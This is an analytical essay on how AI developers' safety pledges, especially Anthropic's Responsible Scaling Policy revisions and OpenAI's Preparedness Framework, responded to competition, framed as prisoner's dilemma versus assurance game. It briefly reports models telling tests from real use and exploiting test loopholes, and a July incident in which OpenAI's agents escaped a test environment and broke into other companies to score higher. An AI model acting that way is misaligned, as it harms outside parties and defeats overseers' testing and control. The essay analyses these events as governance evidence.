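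The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks emerges slowly, so governments that act early may lock in ineffective measures, while those that wait may leave people exposed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues find that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release even at a firm that has not cut its testing. They also find that most risk management is still voluntary, so developers decide whether outsiders see the plans and test records that would show how competition affected testing.

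## What AI developers did with their safety pledges as rivals advanced

Many safety frameworks contain a pledge to hold a model back until certain safeguards are ready. Developers publish these pledges and revise them in public, so outsiders can see what became of them as rivals caught up, which they rarely can with testing time. Each account of competition predicts something different:

| If developers are | Their pledges should | Evidence against it |
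|---|---|---|
| Identical profit-seekers in a prisoner's dilemma | Weaken together once keeping them becomes expensive | A firm keeps an expensive pledge while a close rival does without |
| Different in lasting ways | Stay stricter at some firms than at others | Strict firms come down to their rivals' level |
| Players in an assurance game | Depend on what rivals do, and tighten when rivals tighten | A firm breaks its pledge although it can see that its rivals are keeping theirs |

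A pledge that depends on rivals does not prove that firms are playing an assurance game. Two firms in a prisoner's dilemma would also rather both validate than both cut validation, so they also have reason to call for common rules. If each firm can check that the other validates, that is enough to keep both validating in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma each would still gain by cutting validation, so only a penalty would stop it.

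### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to have a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), ready before it went further with a model that reached a certain capability. ASL-3, for example, is mainly for models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also hoped to start a race to the top, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), its announcement of a later revision.

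In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. But a company gives up little by publishing a framework while its models are far from the thresholds. Companies also had other reasons to write one, because 16 of them promised governments they would at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and California, New York and the EU later began to require frameworks. Their spread therefore fits all three accounts.

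The ASL-3 safeguards are more informative because they cost Anthropic something. The company switched them on in May 2025, after building classifiers to block dangerous requests about biology and chemistry, and points out that some other companies then adopted similar filters. This is the best evidence for a race to the top, but it does not show that the race would continue under real pressure, since Anthropic could introduce the safeguards at what it calls reasonable cost and did not have to choose between them and its place in the market.

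The early pledges also allowed exceptions. Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version, from October 2024, widened this exception considerably. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

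OpenAI added a similar clause six months later. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and for "Critical" capability it requires safeguards during development too. The April 2025 edition lets OpenAI adjust these requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

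Suppose three developers have safeguards that stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a fourth releases an equally capable model that stops 20%. The clause would let the three weaken their safeguards to somewhere above 20%. The condition about overall risk gets easier to meet as a rival's safeguards get weaker, and here it would not restrain the three much, because anyone with bad intentions could already use the fourth model.

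Such clauses best fit an assurance game. If every developer had one, none would have reason to lower its standards first, and high standards could last until an unscrupulous firm entered the market. This resembles Dewatripont and Tirole's race to the ethical bottom, except that written policies now permit the decline in advance. But a profit-seeking firm in a prisoner's dilemma would willingly sign one too, since it gives up nothing by signing and may find the clause useful later.

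### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In the 2024 edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company publicly promised that it would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops that language. These are the main changes:

| Subject | Before | From February 2026 |
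|---|---|---|
| Pausing when safeguards are not ready | Promised in general, with the exit described above | Promised only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Kept whatever rivals do |
| Security that would stop theft by hostile states | Required at a later threshold | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Models that automate AI research | Anthropic had to show that it had made the risk acceptable once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold, and a recommendation that all developers make a strong argument for safety |
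| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months, which also covers some models in internal use |

Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It weakened promises about the future, which had so far placed little burden on it.

Anthropic gave several reasons for rewriting its policy, not all of them about competition. Its tests could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The company also cited a report by RAND, a research institute, that judged the highest level of security for a model's weights "currently not possible".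 A company with no rivals would have run into the same problems and might have rewritten its policy too.

Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others. It says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore weakened its pledge because of what it expected rivals to do, as a firm in an assurance game does when it doubts the others. A firm looking for an excuse would give the same reason, since nobody can check a forecast.

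The timing fits the account in which developers are identical profit-seekers. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold of being able to replace an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make a full case that it had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later. It did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it released the previous model, so it had not simply stopped assessing these risks.

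Williams and Freund report another argument for the change. When reaching a threshold triggers very expensive safeguards or a pause, a company has a reason not to admit that its model has reached it. Milder consequences should make companies more honest about this, but they also mean that less happens when a company does declare that its model has reached the threshold.

### Promises that depend on competitors

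An appendix to version 3.0 sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. Two concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress into one year.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
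- **All competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could copy the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but it need not delay anything.

No promise to delay applies when several firms are close together and at least one is careless, which is the case the race argument is about. This case becomes more likely as the number of rivals grows. If each competitor independently has an 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that at least one falls short is 36% with two competitors and 67% with five.

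Asking for strong evidence about every rival also implies that a firm expects to do very badly if it is careful alone. In the illustrative assurance game, a firm that validates alone gets 1 and needs to be 50% sure that its rival will validate too. With the other payoffs unchanged, requiring 95% certainty would make sense only if validating alone gave −17, compared with 4 from validating together. Anthropic may believe that falling behind would be that bad. If it doesn't, its bar is higher than an assurance game requires, and the pledge will seldom take effect.

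The commitment to copy better safeguards is the part that most resembles a race to the top, because a rival's improvement can only raise Anthropic's standard. Williams and Freund think it valuable and hope others will adopt it. But because of the clause about cost, an inexpensive filter would spread from one firm to the next, while an extra two months of testing probably would not.

### What critics made of the change

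Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 but became more positive on closer reading. Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have brought scrutiny and perhaps drawn in regulators, whereas a risk report in which Anthropic acknowledges high risk and justifies the release will cause less alarm. In terms of the reputation model, the old pledge raised the detection rate because buyers and journalists knew exactly what a breach would look like.

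They also fear that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will weaken them without adding anything in return. They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval before it releases very capable models. In their view, a firm that blames a collective action problem should also push harder for regulation, because regulation is the way to solve such problems.

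In Anthropic's defence, they argue that it had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the exit when the time came, which would tempt it to play down the extra risk from its own models. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third option, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

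thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is harsher. He objects that Anthropic broke promises on which many people had relied when they made important decisions, and calls the new document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". If the company does not follow its own recommendations to the industry even while it leads, he agrees with the policy researcher Peter Wildeford that its experiment in governing itself has largely failed.

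The two readings differ over whether Anthropic would have kept its old pledge to pause. If it would never have paused, the 2023 policy did not show a lasting difference between firms, and Anthropic merely disclosed this by revising it. If it would have paused, competition, or the expectation of it, has made a stricter firm more like the rest. Either way, the record is evidence against the idea that differences between firms will by themselves preserve a promise that is hard to keep. They may still preserve easier ones, and after the change Anthropic had the highest overall score in the 2026 AI Safety Index.

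Developers also did not all weaken their frameworks together. Meta and four others published or updated fuller frameworks in 2026, as legal deadlines approached. Developers loosened their promises to pause but published more, which is roughly what one would expect if delay puts a developer behind its rivals and lawmakers require documents.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it stated explicitly that it may pause even when the appendix does not require it, and it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, the power to request outside review and approve the reviewers. In May it redefined the more serious of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" a well-supported team. A model must now be able to replace one of the world's few leading specialists, which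 looks harder to meet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Some of these changes tighten the policy and some loosen it, so they do not favour any of the three accounts.

Anthropic has also met some of the goals that it set without reference to rivals. One was to develop an internal method for finding ways round its biological and chemical filters, at least as good as its public bounty programme. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished on 6 October, almost three months early. Work like this can proceed alongside a release, so it shows that Anthropic spends money on safety, but not that it would delay a release for safety.

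### OpenAI's pause

An accident led one developer to accept a delay. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). It had stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, and then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

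The delay grew when OpenAI separately determined on 7 August that an unreleased model, Astra, might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote at the time that Astra had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI kept this pledge despite having close rivals, and writes of "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

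OpenAI's pause could reflect the profit motive, a real difference in caution, or both, since an ordinary profit-seeker would also slow down after bad news. In the worked release example, where the first mover keeps 80% of the market, two firms race when each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe. At 25%, each does better to wait, whatever its rival does. The break-ins gave OpenAI good reason to raise its estimate of that risk, and agents that attack other companies could also expose their owner to legal action.

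The pause was also short, at least for the model closest to release. OpenAI released Astra in early September, about four weeks after the finding about its cyber capability. Outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards were ready by then or the company was in a hurry.

Rivals' reactions would help distinguish between the accounts. If developers were alike and their systems shared the same faults, the news should have made all of them pause. But Anthropic, which had had similar though less severe incidents, did not commit to a pause, and the title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI with Meta. A firm may learn less from another firm's accident than from its own, or be more willing to blame it on the other firm's carelessness. Such a difference between firms would hardly make the market safer.

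### Calls to slow down together

Anthropic's research institute had already written in June that the company expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to back an international system for slowing AI development. They say no company can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI itself had helped to shape the petition's wording.

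In early September, days after OpenAI released Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The same week, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes both men. Altman then told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

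OpenAI was short of computing power at the time and had stopped taking new customers for its $200 subscription. A developer in that position gives up less than usual by postponing a training run, because it can use the chips to serve paying customers instead.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave the most detailed proposal. He had come to think that AI was improving much faster because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

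1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators and left the rest to joint action. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI supported the call but thought that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address Amodei's concern, because OpenAI's agents broke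 out during internal testing.

The evaluators matter most for telling an assurance game from a prisoner's dilemma, because credible evaluators inside both firms might be enough to slow them only in an assurance game. Amodei seems unsure which game he is in. He calls the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment and compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but he also wants governments to require the same of every company. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants voluntary standards until then, because passing laws takes time.

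Governments were less keen on a slowdown. President Trump refused one because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's development and preserve an American monopoly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said that the United States could not pause because China would not. This was awkward for companies hoping to solve a collective action problem, because the government that could impose a common rule believes it is in a race itself.

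On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes its four layers of control: each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that this works, hire an independent outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

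The accord sets no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord may still raise standards among the firms with the weakest safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI already had much of what it calls for, but xAI, which received an F in the AI Safety Index, would have to change a good deal to carry it out.

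Anthropic's position had not changed by late October, when its investor filing, as thezvi reads it, still promised only the evaluators. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that the company said after the accord that "you can't do safety from second place". A firm that believes this will join a slowdown with its rivals but won't be the one to start it.

### Whose interests a slowdown serves

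Sceptics see these calls for regulation as a way to protect the companies that make them. Amodei wants the federal government to be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compares him to a drug company that designs the approval process for generic drugs so that none can pass, and predicts that open-source developers would suffer most.

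The objection has some merit because the cost of complying with rules is largely fixed. If outside audits cost $50 million a year, they would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, but half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $100 million. Anthropic suggests in its policy that regulators should spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, which would weaken the objection if lawmakers followed the advice.

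Whether a slowdown favours the leaders also depends on what it limits. Suppose the leader's model scores 100 on a measure of capability, a follower's scores 80, and each can gain 10 points a year. If a rule caps the score at 110, the follower catches up in three years. If the rule instead halves each firm's yearly gain, the leader stays 20 points ahead for as long as the rule lasts. Amodei proposes limiting the rate. A critic can fairly say that this suits a company near the front, though it is also the natural way to buy time for safety research.

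Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing stock market listings, and doubts that commercial rivals can restrain themselves as scientists did in 1975, when they agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. As a counterexample, it cites Boeing, which hid the 737 Max's limitations while trying to catch up with Airbus.

A company's lobbying is better evidence of its motives than its essays. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in thezvi's summary of a critic's complaint, made it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Both efforts are hard to reconcile with the companies' stated wish to be restrained.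 Amodei answered the critic by listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including its strict biology filters, its delay of Mythos and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Thezvi accepts that these decisions were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

A company can be both self-interested and sincerely afraid, and a joint slowdown could make the public safer even if the companies wanted it for bad reasons. But the criticism adds a possibility that the three predictions leave out. Firms may have the same scruples and differ only in their position in the race, in which case the leaders would ask for common rules because the rules help them stay ahead.

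### The antitrust obstacle

Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law would make a deal difficult even for companies that trusted one another. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

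Courts might not accept safety as a defence in an antitrust case. When a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from the dangers of price competition, the Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient in AI cases, where the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general, who can sue whatever the federal government decides.

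The legal risk depends on the design:

| Form of pause | Antitrust risk | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | Small, because rivals carry on |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Intermediate | Larger, if the contracts bind |
| The companies sign a formal agreement | High | Largest, if they can verify it |

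The features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for breaking the rules, are also the evidence a prosecutor would need. Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission address safety in new guidance on cooperation between competitors, on which they have opened a public inquiry. The cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. He does not expect one soon, and he opposes a general exemption because companies could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

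This gives the conditional pledges another explanation, since a company that is not allowed to sign an agreement with its rivals can still announce how it will respond to what they do. Anthropic's appendix takes this form, so it could reflect legal advice as much as the company's view of the competition. The White House accord probably avoids the problem because it covers controls and audits and does not restrict output.

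### A threshold without a pause

The conditional pledges faced their first serious test in November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces the wording of Anthropic's filings. In an amended version, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In a second amendment, on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In a safety report dated the day before, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold.

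Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast, which one would not expect from a company that bends its measurements to suit itself. This supports the argument that firms are more honest about thresholds when crossing them is less burdensome. The declaration commits Anthropic to the security and monitoring work it had planned for this point, and to outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on models that meet the threshold.

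Anthropic's current policy does not commit the company to a delay. Its promise to delay if it is the clear leader applies only if no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and in September OpenAI had announced an automated "research intern" and an unreleased model more powerful than Astra. Its promise to delay if the rest of the industry is careful requires strong evidence that every such competitor can show that catastrophic risk is contained. That is hard to reconcile with Pachocki's statement that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring. Under the 2024 policy, reaching this level without adequate safeguards implied a pause, unless Anthropic used the policy's exit clause.

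OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to admit evaluators, whose findings could change which promise applies. If evaluators reported that OpenAI's safeguards were strong, and any other competitor with such a model also had strong safeguards, Anthropic would have to match them or delay. Doing so would be good evidence of an assurance game. If it rewrote the appendix instead, the prisoner's dilemma would be the better description, and probably only a rule with penalties would hold either company back.
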